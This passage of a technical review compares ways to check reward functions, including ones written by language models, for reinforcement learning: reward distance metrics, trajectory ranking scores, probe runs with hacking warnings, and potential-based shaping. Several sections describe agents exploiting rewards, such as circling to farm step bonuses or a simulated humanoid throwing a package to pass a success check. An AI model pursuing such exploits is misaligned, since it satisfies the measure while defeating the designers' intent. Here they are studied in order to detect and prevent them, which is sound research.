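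Impossible jumps should be less of a problem for reward code than for a neural network, since a formula such as 0.05 times the reduction in distance behaves the same way for long jumps as for short ones. Code with special cases might still have trouble with them. For example, a function that checks whether the agent has just passed through the door could return an arbitrary value for a jump between rooms.

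### STARC and the zero test

The STARC metrics of Skalse and colleagues ignore redistribution as well as shaping and scale, whereas EPIC and DARD count redistribution as a difference. One of the canonical forms they use is *value-adjusted levelling*:

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

S′ is the state that follows when the agent takes action a in state s. V(s) is the expected return from s under some fixed policy, which can be as simple as acting at random. The expected value of R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′) is the expected return from taking a once and then following the fixed policy. The canonical form is therefore the advantage of a over the fixed policy's average behavior in s.

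This form is linear, so the canonical form of a sum is the sum of the canonical forms:

c(R + F) = c(R) + c(F)

If c(F) is 0 everywhere, no action is ever better than another under F alone. Adding F to any base reward R then leaves c(R) unchanged, so the ranking of all policies stays the same. A designer can therefore check that a generated term preserves this ranking without knowing the base reward.

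The bonus of 0.2 in the three-state task doesn't meet this condition. The canonical forms below use a fixed policy that chooses "forward" and "stay" equally often.

| Action | Base reward | Bonus | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward from s₀ | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| Stay in s₀ | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.17 |
| Forward from s₁ | 0.35 | −0.13 | 0.22 |
| "Stay" in s₁ (back to s₀) | −0.35 | 0.13 | −0.22 |

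In s₁ the bonus favors going back over finishing by 0.26, because going back lets the agent collect it again. The base reward favors finishing by 0.70, so the combined reward still favors finishing, though less strongly.

A STARC metric divides each canonical form by its size and measures the distance between the results. If size and distance are both Euclidean, the metric ranges from 0 to 2. Adding a bonus of 0.2 puts the reward at a distance of 0.27 from the base reward, and a bonus of 0.4 puts it at 0.73. The best policy changes at a bonus of about 0.32, so only the larger bonus changes it, but the distances alone don't show where that change occurs.

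The distances do come with bounds on regret. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of policy π under R₁, and let d be the distance between R₁ and R₂. Suppose R₂ ranks π₂ at least as high as π₁. Skalse and colleagues prove that switching from π₁ to π₂ then costs at most

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d

where U doesn't depend on the rewards. They also prove that for some pair of policies, the cost is at least L · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d, with another positive constant L. By the upper bound, a small enough distance guarantees a small loss even if the optimal policy changes. By the lower bound, any positive distance means that the rewards disagree about some pair of policies. Those might be two bad policies, though, so a positive distance doesn't show that the best policy has changed.

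Skalse and colleagues criticize EPIC for lacking both guarantees. Its bound depends on the size of the rewards, ‖R_A‖, instead of the range of returns that policies can achieve. If a reward has large values for steps that never occur, the bound allows a loss much larger than any policy could incur. EPIC can also give a positive distance between two rewards that rank all policies identically. They show that DARD has the same fault, using an environment where three states follow each other in a fixed cycle whatever the agent does. Every policy is equally good there, but the DARD distance can still be positive because its last term includes impossible steps.

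The main experiment compared 49,152 pairs of random rewards in randomly generated environments with 32 states and four actions. It tested how well each of 223 ways of comparing rewards correlated with the regret of optimal policies. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for value-adjusted levelling when all three used the same measure of length. Measuring length with absolute values instead of squares raised the last figure to 0.873. The choice of measure mattered more for EPIC's canonical form, whose correlation fell to 0.052 with one combination of measures. Random rewards don't resemble a sensible task reward plus a few bonuses, so these correlations may not hold for reward terms written by language models.

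EPIC's independence from the dynamics is still useful when the dynamics may change after training. Gleave and colleagues compare two rewards on a 3×3 grid that both lead the agent along the middle row, but one gives −4 for falling off a "cliff" beside that row. If every move succeeds, the optimal policy is the same for both, yet their EPIC distance is 0.27. If the agent sometimes slips, the cliff makes a detour along the top row worthwhile. A distance tied to the dynamics of a simulator where nothing slips could miss this difference, which would matter to someone who trains there and then moves to a real robot.

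### Steps missing from the sample

In large environments, all these methods estimate their averages from sampled steps, so they can overlook a flaw in a place the sample doesn't reach. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage to demonstrate this. The agent has to get around a wall to a goal, and Mirage equals the true reward except near one remote spot, where it gives more than the goal does. The distance from the true reward depended heavily on who collected the sample:

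| Source of the sample | EPIC distance of Mirage | EPIC distance of a good learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.017 | 0.036 |
| An expert | 0.00005 | 0.034 |
| A mixture of both | 0.397 | 0.026 |

When the comparison uses data from random actions alone or an expert alone, Mirage looks better than a learned reward that works. Agents trained on Mirage had an average return of −30.4, compared with −5.5 for those trained on the working reward. Combining the two sources exposed the problem because the expert gets past the wall and the random actions then take the agent away from the usual route. A generated bonus for reaching an out-of-the-way state would be equally easy to miss.

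Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, point out that an agent can usually make only a small share of the transitions between states. A 10×10 grid would have at least 10,000 transitions if every cell could lead to every other, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can make only about 400. When the rewards come from recorded data, missing values distort EPIC's averages, so the paper's own distance measure adds terms to compensate. Generated code largely avoids this problem because one can run it on any pair of states one can construct.

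They also object that STARC needs the value function V, which can take about as much computation as learning a policy. The objection is fair when there is only one reward to check. But a search like Eureka's produces 16 candidates per round, and V always refers to the same fixed policy, so the candidates could all share one set of recorded steps. Only the estimate of V would have to be redone for each.

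Continuous states and actions cause a more serious problem for the zero test. Skalse and colleagues estimated a STARC distance on Reacher by sampling. A reward that differed from the true one only by random potential-based shaping should have had a distance of 0, but the estimate was 0.90. The estimate was 1.26 for a reward with a second, less important target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the opposite of the true reward. These estimates are in the right order, which is enough for ranking candidates, but a designer can't tell from an estimate of 0.90 whether a term is harmless. Skalse and colleagues attribute the error to sampling noise, which always increases the distance. A designer could run the same estimate on a term known to be potential-based, as Jenner and Gleave did with their fit, and see whether the generated term has a noticeably larger distance.

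### When there is no trusted base reward

Distances from a base reward are useful only if the base reward is right. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends them when the true rewards are available. When they aren't, Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing rewards from different methods with each other, since a large cluster of similar rewards is more likely to be correct. That argument is weak for 16 candidates from one language model, because the candidates may all reflect the same misunderstanding.

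A person can usually say which of two attempts at a task is better, even without being able to write a reward. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, from *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025), measures how well a reward agrees with such judgments. It takes pairs of trajectories (complete records of what an agent did) that a person has ranked, and ranks each pair again by return. The coefficient is

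σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

where P is the number of pairs on which the two rankings agree and Q the number on which they are opposed. X₀ counts pairs tied only by the reward, and Y₀ pairs tied only by the person. The result runs from −1 to 1.

Muslimani and colleagues illustrate the comparison with a self-driving car. A safe trip has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A policy that crashes on one trip in ten has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked, while most people would rather leave the car parked. The human and reward rankings of these four options agree on five of the six pairs and disagree on one, which gives a score of (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

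The same comparison would have exposed the circling problem before training if someone had included a circling trajectory. A person would rank a direct solution above endless circling, but the combined reward ranks a wide circle higher. Muslimani and colleagues recommend a varied set of trajectories and get theirs from agents partly trained on different rewards. In their test environment, coefficients from 12 trajectories correlated highly with those from 1,200.

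Potential-based shaping doesn't affect the coefficient as long as the two trajectories in each pair start from the same state or state distribution. If they start from different states, shaping subtracts a different Φ(s₀) from each return, which can reverse the ranking. In tasks that end, the terminal potential must also be 0.

They tested the coefficient with 11 people experienced in reinforcement learning, who had to choose the better of two reward functions for a small grid world in which an agent must eat and drink. Participants chose the one that trained better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the reward functions, 93% when they also had the coefficient, and 95% when a plot of the rankings was added. On a seven-point scale, they rated the work's demands at 3.19 with the reward functions alone, 1.96 with the coefficient, and 1.83 with the coefficient and plot. But the "expert"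 ranking they were given came from the task's own performance measure, so it had none of the errors a real person would make, and the study did not count the time needed to produce a ranking.

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, gave another 11 practitioners a harder task, tuning the eight weights of a reward for landing a spacecraft. One of the researchers supplied the preferences by comparing 148 pairs of video clips. All the participants saw the return of each clip, but only six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six participants' final rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts on average, compared with 20% for the other five.

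The standard error in the group of five was also 20 percentage points. With five people, that is possible only if one reward worked nearly every time and the other four hardly ever did. The improvement is statistically significant but is based on very few people. Tuning also still took many adjustments, an average of 44 with the coefficient and 50 without it, so the researchers then trained reward models to maximize a smooth version of the coefficient directly.

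### Use on rewards from language models

No published work appears to have applied EPIC, DARD or STARC to reward code written by a language model. The closest case is *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which uses the EPIC distance to compare rewards from CLIP with a true reward. CLIP's reward is a similarity score, not a program, and the true reward was known.

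Checks on generated code before training are usually more basic. Cardenoso and Caarls test whether each function runs and returns a value of the right shape and type, and send it back to the language model if it doesn't. A function that gives 0.02 for every forward step would pass these checks.

CARD, the system in *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (2024), is closer to the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. It checks whether the reward code gives successful trajectories a higher return than failed ones, and reports the result to the language model. In one example, where a robot arm has to unlock a door, the model used this feedback to add a large reward for success and revise its reward for closing the gripper, and the success rate rose significantly. The check requires only recorded trajectories and labels for which ones succeeded. Like the coefficient,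 it can expose an exploit only if the exploit appears in one of those trajectories.

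## Detecting a change from training runs

Training an agent on the candidate reward can reveal exploits that no recorded trajectory contains, because the agent searches for high-reward behavior. A designer can then compare the agent's total reward with how often it finished the task.

### Probe runs and warnings

Wang and colleagues built this comparison into the writing of rewards. In their main experiments on grid worlds, a small language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, revised its own code as follows:

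1. The model reads a description of the task and writes a reward function. A program tries the function on dummy inputs and asks for a new one, up to three times, if it crashes.
2. PPO trains an agent on the function for 500 episodes. This is the probe run.
3. If the agent succeeds in at least 95% of episodes, the revisions stop.
4. Otherwise, a program checks the results against fixed rules. The model receives its previous code, the success rate, the mean reward and any warnings, and writes a new version.
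5. After at most three probes and three revisions, a new agent trains from scratch on the last version for 3,000 episodes.

One rule flags possible reward hacking if the mean reward per episode is above 0.5 and the success rate is below 20%. Another flags shaping that may be too weak if both are below 0.1. A third checks for stalled learning, but it needs more than 1,000 episodes, so it never applies to a 500-episode probe.

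The hacking rule flags the function that gave 0.02 for every forward step. Even an untrained agent choosing at random among seven actions would go forward about 91 times in 640 steps and collect a reward of about 1.8, so the warning would appear before the agent had learned to walk in circles. But the rule would give the same warning at a discount factor of 0.9, where a bonus of 0.02 per step is too small to change the optimal policy, so a high reward with little success suggests that the optimum has changed but doesn't prove it.

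The rules can also misclassify normal progress. Suppose an agent training on the DoorKey program shown earlier has learned to fetch the key and open the door, but then wanders until the step limit. It earns 0.5 for the key and door and perhaps 0.2 for ending four cells closer to the goal, and it loses 0.64 to the time penalty. The total is 0.06 with no success, which the rules would classify as shaping that is too weak. Without the time penalty, the total would be 0.70, which the rules would classify as reward hacking.

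Comparing the returns of successful and failed episodes, as CARD does, avoids these fixed thresholds. Under the function that rewarded forward steps, walking a wide circle for 640 steps earns about 10 without discounting, while solving the task in 20 steps earns about 1.2. Successful episodes therefore earn less than failed ones, which clearly indicates a problem. Under the DoorKey program, a successful episode earns well over 1 and the wandering agent earns 0.06, so the comparison shows no problem.

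This comparison needs at least a few successes, and it doesn't show whether an agent can learn from the reward. For example, the base reward in DoorKey separates success from failure perfectly, but agents trained on it rarely learn to solve the larger grid.

### What the revisions achieved

Wang and colleagues tested 13 environments, most of them with ten random seeds and a separately generated reward for each seed. The table gives average success rates over the last 100 training episodes for seven of the nine grid worlds. No method exceeded 1% on the other two.

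| Task | No shaping | Generated, first attempt | Generated, revised | Hand-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| ObstructedMaze | 0.5% | 7.4% | 6.6% | 6.5% |
| DoorKey-5×5 | 99.8% | 85.3% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

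On LavaGap and FourRooms, agents did best without any shaping. Revision recovered only part of the performance lost in the first attempt. The procedure cannot detect this shortfall because it never runs a probe on the base reward alone. One extra probe of 500 episodes would provide that comparison.

First attempts on DoorKey-8×8 had an average success rate of 58.3%, with a standard deviation of 47 percentage points. That is close to the largest standard deviation possible for ten success rates with that average, so about six of the rewards must have worked almost perfectly and the rest hardly at all.

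Wang and colleagues trained agents on each of five generated rewards, using the same five random seeds, to find out whether the rewards or the seeds caused such differences. On DoorKey-8×8, the choice of reward accounted for 96% of the variance in success (95% interval from 66% to 100%), so a failed probe on this task is good evidence against the reward. On KeyCorridor, the choice of reward accounted for only about 50% (interval from 0% to 90%), so a reward that fails with one seed there may succeed with another.

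### Whether the warnings help

Longer training doesn't explain the gains on DoorKey-8×8. The probes and the final run together take up to 4,500 episodes. Agents trained for that long succeeded 4.7% of the time without shaping and 57.9% of the time with first-attempt rewards.

The warnings explain less of the gain than one might expect. Each revision prompt also contained a fixed list of common mistakes, which told the model not to reward every step, explained which number stands for which action, and warned that small bonuses may be too weak. This list is the same whatever happened in the probe, so it doesn't detect anything. Wang and colleagues tested what happens without the warnings, and without either the warnings or the list:

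| What the model received after each probe | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate and mean reward | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| The same, plus the fixed list | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| The same, plus the list and the warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |

On KeyCorridor, the list accounts for 59 of the 75 points between the first row and the last. The 10-point gain with the warnings on DoorKey-8×8 comes almost entirely from one seed, where success was 1% with the list alone and 100% with the warnings. The difference between the last two rows is not statistically significant on either task.

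In a fairer test, Wang and colleagues gave the first attempt the same advice by putting the list of design checks and complete documentation of the environment into the first prompt. They then trained one agent on the resulting reward and another on a revised version of it. They did this with three language models on two tasks.

| Model and task | First attempt | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5, DoorKey-8×8 | 79.2% | 94.6% |
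| Haiku 4.5, KeyCorridor | 52.1% | 46.5% |
| Opus 5, DoorKey-8×8 | 91.1% | 99.9% |
| Opus 5, KeyCorridor | 84.2% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, DoorKey-8×8 | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, KeyCorridor | 62.7% | 77.9% |

Five of the six averages rose, but none of the differences was significant after correction for six comparisons. For Opus 5 on KeyCorridor, six of the ten pairs were tied and the other four improved. Four changes all go in the same direction by chance one time in eight, and correcting for six comparisons raises that probability to 0.75. The test therefore could not have found a significant difference, however large the four improvements were. The experiment leaves open whether revision helps once the first prompt is good.

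The final training run uses the last revision, which no probe has tested, so if the third revision spoils a good reward, the damage goes undetected until the full run. Wang and colleagues also tried a version that probes two candidates, revises the better one twice using only its scores, probes both revisions and trains on the best of the four. With Haiku and the same number of episodes, it reached 98.4% on DoorKey-8×8 and 61.7% on KeyCorridor, compared with 94.6% and 46.5% for revision with warnings. These differences aren't significant either, but they suggest that choosing rewards by their success rate may work as well as diagnosing what is wrong with them.

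### False alarms

Wang and colleagues also removed the rules one at a time, with three seeds each. Without the hacking rule, success on KeyCorridor rose from 71% to 100%. They suggest that the rule had been raising false alarms, which led the model to revise rewards that were working.

That is plausible, but the experiment is too noisy to show it. Removing the rule for weak shaping also raised success to 100%, and removing the rule for stalled learning lowered it to 18%, even though that rule never applied to these probes. Chance alone can therefore move the average by more than 50 points. Another experiment used up to five seeds per setting. Raising the hacking rule's reward threshold from 0.3 to 1.0 should have reduced false alarms, but success on KeyCorridor fell from 74% to 48%.

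The 86.7% in the main results for KeyCorridor is also uncertain. Wang and colleagues ran the same procedure with its default settings in several other experiments, with three to five seeds each, and the averages for KeyCorridor ranged from 35% to 71%. For DoorKey-8×8, the averages ranged from 93% to 100%.

The false alarms are much clearer in two locomotion tasks, HalfCheetah and Hopper, where a simulated robot has to move forward as fast as it can. These tasks have no definition of success, so the program recorded a success rate of 0%, while the mean reward was around 2,000. The program reported reward hacking after every probe, so the model removed terms that had been helping.

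Wang and colleagues replaced the rule for these tasks with one that checks whether the return falls or stagnates during the probe. This stopped the false alarms but produced no clear improvement. On Hopper, agents trained on the simulator's own reward had an average return of 453 with 1,000 episodes of training and 882 with 1,600. Agents trained on the revised rewards reached only 472 in 1,000 episodes. The low returns on Hopper were therefore mostly due to short training, which revising the reward cannot fix.

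### Comparing rewards partway through training

A probe that starts with an untrained agent shows how a reward works at the beginning of training. To compare rewards at a later stage, a designer can save an agent partway through training, including its value estimates and optimizer state, and make a copy for each candidate reward. The designer trains each copy briefly on its own reward, then scores them all with the same measure of success. Because the copies start identical, differences between them come from the rewards or from chance during the short run. Repeating the comparison with new seeds shows whether the same reward keeps producing the best score.

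Such rankings are unreliable while the agent is weak. Suppose that after the short run one copy succeeds 2% of the time and another 4%, and the designer tests each on 100 episodes. The worse copy will tie or win in about a quarter of such tests. With success rates of 40% and 80%, this would almost never happen.

A weak agent doesn't reach the situations where some rewards matter, and more testing doesn't solve this problem. In DoorKey, a bonus for approaching the goal after the door is open has no effect on an agent that never opens the door. A reward for finding the key would do better in an early comparison, even if the goal bonus would be more useful later. It may then be best to train on the key reward first and switch to the goal bonus later.

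When training switches to a new reward, the agent's value estimates are wrong at first because they still reflect the old one, and the agent may lose skills it had learned. One possible remedy is to add γV(s′) − V(s) to the new reward, using the old value estimates V as a potential. If V is held fixed and set to 0 at terminal states, this preserves the new reward's optimal policies, but the agent's success rate can still fall after the switch.

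### Success without following the instruction

All these checks depend on a trustworthy measure of success. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) give an example where a high success rate hides the problem. The instruction is for a simulated humanoid to walk up to a package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to a goal location. When they used Eureka to design the reward, the humanoid threw the package to the goal. The success measure checks where the package ends up, so it counts the throw as a success.

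Their own system splits the instruction into subtasks, such as standing behind the package and pushing it. After each training run, a vision-language model scores each subtask between 0 and 1 from videos of the policy and explains its scores. The reward whose policy has the highest average score goes into the next round, together with a summary of what went wrong.

On 12 tabletop tasks and four humanoid tasks, the resulting policies followed the instructions more closely than those from other methods, but on some tasks they succeeded less often than Eureka's. Lee and colleagues used a vision-language model both in the search and to measure how well policies followed instructions, so a mistake common to such models could affect both.

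Averaging the subtask scores can also hide the violation that matters most. A humanoid that approaches the package, stands behind it and touches it correctly but then throws it would score 1, 1, 1 and 0, which still averages 0.75. A designer who cares about the throw has to look at the separate scores.

### Faults in the reward and faults in learning

In a small environment, researchers can compute the optimal policy directly to see whether a reward favors the wrong behavior or is only hard to learn from. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) did this for rewards written by people.

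The study used a grid world called Hungry Thirsty, with food in one corner and water in another. At each step, the agent has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. The goal is to spend as many of the 200 steps as possible not hungry. A reward function for this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

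Thirty people with experience in reinforcement learning each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. Booth and colleagues then tested whether each reward led to the intended behavior, using value iteration, which calculates an approximately optimal policy from the rules of the environment. 25 of the 30 rewards led to the intended behavior when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 did in every layout, including those with food and water in opposite corners.

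One participant's reward gave 0.5 per step for being hungry but not thirsty, 1 for being neither, and −0.05 for being both. When the food and water are in opposite corners of a 4×4 grid, they are nine steps apart, and the agent gets from the water to the food without becoming thirsty, which would prevent it from eating, only 39% of the time (0.9⁹). The best policy under this reward is then to stay by the water and collect 0.5 per step. In the easiest layout, the trip takes three steps and the agent arrives able to eat 73% of the time. The best policy there is the intended one, so a probe run in that layout would not reveal the flaw.

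Most participants (83%) said they chose their numbers based on how good each situation was. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time, which is why staying by the water earns so much reward.

A reward with the right optimal policy can still work with one algorithm and fail with another. Booth and colleagues trained four algorithms on each of 107 rewards that participants had tried. All of these rewards had the intended optimal policy, at least in the easier layouts. With one reward, agents using DDQN spent an average of 46 steps per episode not hungry over the course of training, while agents using A2C almost never ate. In 30 further runs, the averages were about 28 steps for DDQN and 3 for A2C.

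They also ranked the 107 rewards by how well agents performed under each algorithm and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree on the order of every pair of rewards and 0 if they agree on half. Across the six pairs of algorithms, τ ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. The highest value was for PPO and A2C, whose rankings still disagreed on more than a third of the pairs of rewards.

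Changing a single setting had a similar effect. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 rewards using Q-learning at two learning rates, which control how far each experience moves the estimates. The two rankings had a τ of only 0.11. The learning rate does not affect which policy is optimal, so the disagreement must come from how the agents learned, including random variation between runs. When they changed the discount factor instead, τ was between 0.04 and 0.12, but this can also change the optimal policy, so those figures do not separate the two causes.

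People who choose a reward by trial and error therefore tend to overfit it to their own algorithm. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easiest layout, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. This criterion is fairly easy to meet, because an advantage of four steps per 200-step episode with any one of the algorithms was enough, but some differences were much larger. One participant abandoned a reward that kept DDQN agents fed for 28 steps per episode and submitted one that kept them fed for only 0.2.

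The participants tried about four rewards each. A search like Eureka's tries 400 and evaluates each by training with PPO at fixed settings, so it has far more chances to find a reward that works only under those conditions. Wang and colleagues also used only PPO, so some of the failures they attribute to rewards may be specific to that algorithm. Retraining on the chosen reward with another algorithm or learning rate would test whether the result depends on the training setup. Booth and colleagues recommend keeping two rewards, one that defines the task and one that the designer tunes along with the algorithm's other settings, and using only the first to compare algorithms.

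## Generating potentials instead of rewards

Tests and probe runs look for faults in a reward after a language model has written it. A designer can also limit what the model contributes in the first place. The model then supplies only the potential Φ, and fixed code turns Φ into a shaping term. A minimal version of that code looks like this:

```python
def start_episode(state, memory):
    memory["last"] = potential(state)

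def shaped_reward(base, next_state, ended, memory):
    new = 0.0 if ended else potential(next_state)
    shaping = GAMMA * new - memory["last"]
    memory["last"] = new
    return base + shaping
```

The model controls only `potential`, so it can't omit the base reward or the discount factor, or leave a nonzero potential at the end of an episode. Because `memory` stores the last potential, the terms cancel whatever `potential` returns, even if it gives the same state different scores, and the optimal policies stay the same as under the base reward.

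The design therefore needs a base reward that defines the task. Without one, every policy would have the same return, −Φ(s₀), and the agent would have nothing to learn.

### Potentials from comparisons of images

Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, built a system of this kind called VLM-PBRS. The designer provides a sparse base reward and a one-sentence goal, such as opening the microwave door. The system then works as follows:

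1. A simulated robot acts for 10,000 steps without guidance, and the program saves images of what happens.
2. The program draws 20 random pairs of saved images. For each pair, a vision-language model describes what the images have in common and how they differ with respect to the goal. It then answers 0 if the first image is closer to the goal, 1 if the second is, and −1 if there is no difference.
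3. A smaller network learns a score r for each image from these labels, in the same way as a reward model.
4. The potential is Φ = 0.9 · sigmoid(r), where the sigmoid function converts any number into one between 0 and 1. In terminal states, Φ is 0.
5. The program recomputes the shaping reward of every step in the replay buffer, the store of past experience from which the agent learns.
6. The robot continues training, and the program returns to step 2 after every 4,000 steps.

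A run of a million steps needs about 5,000 labels, far fewer than if the model scored every step. Müller and Kudenko used models with 8 and 16 billion parameters, each of which runs on a single GPU.

The factor of 0.9 keeps the potential below the goal reward of 1. If the episode ends at the goal, the reward for the last step is therefore always positive, at least 1 − 0.9 = 0.1.

Recomputing the stored rewards ensures that both values in each shaping term come from the same potential. The agent's value estimates still reflect the old potential for a while, but the resulting error in each state is the same for every action, so the ranking of the actions should not change. With neural networks this holds only approximately, and Müller and Kudenko say the changing rewards could hinder convergence.

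They tested VLM-PBRS on four tabletop tasks from the Meta-World collection and three from Franka Kitchen, where a robot arm works in a cluttered kitchen. The base reward is 1 for each step that the object is in its goal position. They also trained agents on this sparse reward alone, on a hand-written dense reward, and on a version of RL-VLM-F, which uses the learned score directly as a reward. They added the sparse reward to RL-VLM-F's score to make the comparison fair. Each method had five training runs per task.

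| Task | Label accuracy | Score used as a potential | Score used as a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microwave | 75.3% | Better than sparse reward alone | Similar improvement |
| Top burner | 70.2% | Better | Interfered with learning |
| Light switch | 60.4% | Better | Interfered with learning |
| Button press | 59.4% | Better, and faster than the hand-written reward | Interfered with learning |
| Window open | 54.7% | Better | Similar improvement |
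| Door open | 48.5% | Slightly better | Dropped below sparse reward |
| Drawer open | 47.7% | Slightly better | Dropped below sparse reward |

On the button and window tasks, all runs with VLM-PBRS approached the optimal policy within 200,000 steps. Learning in the kitchen was slower and less reliable.

Müller and Kudenko attribute RL-VLM-F's failures to suboptimal policies that the faulty scores encouraged. That is possible, but the scores would have to be quite bad to change the optimal policy. According to the listed settings, the learned score lies between 0 and 1. An expert reaches the goal within 50 steps, and the discounted sparse reward from then on totals about 60 at γ = 0.99. An agent that stays somewhere else can earn at most about 99 from the learned score. Going to the goal is therefore still better as long as the learned score averages above 0.4 along the route and at the goal.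 In some of these tasks, the added reward may have slowed learning without changing the optimal policy.

### How wrong the labels can be

Müller and Kudenko measured label accuracy on 100 images per task, showing the model every pair in both orders. The labels for the door and drawer tasks were no more accurate than always choosing the first image, which would be right 49.5% of the time.

On the Meta-World tasks, the model was strongly biased toward the second image, choosing it in 94% of comparisons on the window task. When the model answers "second" for both orders of a pair, one answer is correct and the other is wrong, so only pairs where it picks the same image in both orders can raise accuracy above 50%. Each of those pairs requires the model to choose the first image once. It did so only 639 times on the window task, so it ranked at most 639 of the 4,950 pairs consistently. For overall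 accuracy to reach 54.7%, at least 90% of those consistent rankings must have been correct.

This may explain why such inaccurate labels still helped. The program puts the images in random order, so a label that depends only on position favors each image equally often. Training on such labels makes the two images' scores more similar, and the few informative labels then determine which image scores higher. The same calculation is less encouraging for the drawer task, because the consistent rankings there were wrong more often than right.

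To control the accuracy exactly, Müller and Kudenko replaced the model with a program that knew the true distances and flipped a chosen share of its labels. They tested this on the door task, with 20 training runs per accuracy level. More accurate labels led to faster learning, with gains in efficiency at 60% accuracy and above. Below 50%, agents tended to do worse than the sparse baseline early in training because the potential pushed them away from the goal. But even with every label wrong, agents learned to open the door and eventually did better than those trained on the sparse reward alone.

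The theorem explains why wrong labels didn't prevent success, but not why agents with wrong labels did better than agents with no labels. Müller and Kudenko suggest that shaping improves exploration even when it guides the agent in the wrong direction. The size of the replay buffer may also have contributed, since it held 200,000 steps for agents with shaping and a million for agents with only the sparse reward.

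### A potential that depends on subgoals

*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* gives the language model a larger role. The model first breaks a task into subgoals, such as picking up the key and opening the door. It then scores from 0 to 1 how close the agent is to completing the current subgoal g. The potential Φ(s, g) is this score times a constant c. When the agent completes a subgoal, the next one becomes active. The program also prompts the model for a new plan at regular intervals and whenever a subgoal takes too long.

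The paper states that the scores can be arbitrarily wrong in any state without changing the optimal policies. Its proof treats the state and the subgoal together as one larger state and then uses the telescoping sum. However, the algorithm computes the shaping term as

F = γΦ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g)

with the old subgoal g in both places, even if the step completes g and activates another subgoal. Suppose the subgoal changes from g to h when the agent arrives in state s_k after k steps. The step into s_k adds γ^k Φ(s_k, g) to the return, and the step out of it subtracts γ^k Φ(s_k, h). These don't cancel. Each change of subgoal leaves

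γ^k [Φ(s_k, g) − Φ(s_k, h)]

in the return. The agent has just completed g and has barely begun h, so with accurate scores the first potential is near c and the second is near 0. The residue is then a bonus of nearly c for completing a subgoal.

Such a bonus can change the optimal policy even if every score is accurate. Suppose the goal is one step away and worth 1, but the plan starts with a button that has no effect. Pressing the button takes one step, and reaching the goal from there takes two more. With c = 1, let the score for the button subgoal be 0.1 at the start and 1 after the press. The score for the next subgoal, reaching the goal, is 0.2 at the button and 0.6 one step closer. At γ = 0.99, the returns are:

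| Behavior | Base reward | Algorithm as published | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the goal | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Press the button first | 0.98 | 1.67 | 0.88 |

As published, the shaping term makes the useless detour the best policy. The correction is to update the subgoal first and then compute

F = γΦ(s′, g′) − Φ(s, g)

where g′ is the subgoal that is active after the step. This is the potential-based form for the combined state, so the proof then works, provided that the potential is 0 when the episode ends. It also needs only one new score per step, because the program can reuse Φ(s′, g′) as the starting potential of the next step.

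The agent can even earn the same bonus again if it drops the key and a new plan includes picking it up. It can also earn a bonus without completing anything if replanning replaces a subgoal scored 0.9 with one scored 0.1.

The corrected term has a practical drawback. When the agent completes a subgoal, its potential falls from perhaps 0.9 to 0.2, so the step that completes the subgoal earns about −0.7. The optimal policies are safe, but the signal discourages progress while the agent is learning. A designer can avoid this by counting completed subgoals in the potential, for example with

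Φ = c · (completed subgoals + current score) / total subgoals

With three subgoals and c = 1, completing the first then raises the potential from 0.30 to 0.40 instead of lowering it.

The paper's numerical check could not have revealed the residue because its three-state task has no subgoals. The training experiment could not have revealed it either, because the researchers switched shaping off by setting c to 0. They ran a 14-billion-parameter model without a GPU, so scoring every step would have taken weeks.

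They instead tested an agent that received the current subgoal as an extra input. On a 6×6 DoorKey grid with 30,000 training steps and three seeds, it succeeded in 9.3% of episodes, compared with 28.1% for ordinary PPO. The intervals overlap, and the training was too short for either to do well. The agent never advanced to a second subgoal by completing the first. The language model wrote instructions such as turning left to face the wall, but the program that checks for completion looked for phrases such as "pick up" and "unlock the door".

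In a separate test on 20 MiniGrid tasks, the plans averaged eight subgoals, 5.3 of which had no match in a hand-written plan. The published shaping term could have given a separate bonus for completing each of these unnecessary subgoals.

### Score differences without a base reward

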